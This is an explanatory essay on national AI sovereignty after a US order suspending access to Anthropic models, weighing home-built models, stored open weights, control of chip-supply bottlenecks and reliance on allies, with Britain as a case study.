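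South Korea's serious national effort produced A.X K1, a large Korean-language model. A group led by SK Telecom trained it in about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips, whereas Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre has around 550,000 chips. A.X K1 and Switzerland's Apertus are both weaker than the best models, but the canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and it did so better than one of Meta's Llama models. National models like these are useful for local languages and private data, but they would not replace Mythos.

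The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagree about whether Europe should try to build competitive AI of its own. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chips and computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should instead secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats.

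Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the United States could deny others the use of GPS. But a European model that matched Fable 5 would soon be out of date, whereas a navigation system will still be useful in ten years. Röttger therefore has the stronger argument for the next few years if cost is the only consideration.

### Running published models

Open weights give most countries the best protection for their money. A government that has stored a model's weights and has enough computers to run it can keep using it whatever the American or Chinese government decides. A small country could also adapt such a model to its own language for a few million dollars.

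Having the computers to run a model is as important as having its weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips working together to run Kimi K3. Most users would reach a model of that size through a cloud company, which a government could order to cut off access. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store weights domestically, build enough computing capacity to run them and practise switching to that domestic system.

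Access to future open-weight models is less certain. In July 2026, there were reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others defended open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington. If the United States limited which open models its allies could use, those allies might depend on the US government for both their main supply of models and their backup.

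### Controlling a bottleneck

A country can also make something that frontier developers need. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make memory for AI chips. Brause and Mulani, in *Visions of Sovereign AI*, rate the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as "partially sovereign", ahead of Britain and the EU as a whole. The British government wants a similar position. Baroness Lloyd, its spokeswoman in the House of Lords, said it aimed to develop "technologies that no one else can do without", according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

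Controlling a bottleneck gives little protection on its own. The June order covered Samsung and SK Hynix even though both are important suppliers to the American AI industry. Washington can cut off a model within hours, while a halt in memory shipments would take weeks or months to slow American developers and would cost the Korean companies a great deal of money. A bottleneck is therefore more useful for negotiating guaranteed access in advance than for restoring access in an emergency.

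### Relying on an ally

Most countries can get frontier models only through an ally, which can attach conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export terms and limits on its cooperation with China in return for help with a very large AI campus, and its data centres would still depend on American chips. By CNAS's count, more than three-fifths of sovereign AI infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have a disclosed American partner.

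American developers also need foreign customers, which gives them a reason to oppose sudden bans, but that interest did not stop the Commerce Department in June. A treaty or contract that set out when access could end, required notice, and protected hospitals and power companies would help more, though it would still depend on the American government honoring it in a crisis.

Britain has strong AI researchers and a respected testing institute, and it is buying more computing power. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain can run, test and adapt good models, but that only diplomacy can secure its access to the best American ones.

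For countries with less money, CSET argues that adopting AI quickly can matter more than owning it. This fits Ding's argument that countries gain most from a technology by spreading it widely. A country could adopt American models now and keep a tested open-weight backup for essential services. In a presidential memorandum of June 2026, the US government similarly told its own security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of the systems that run them.
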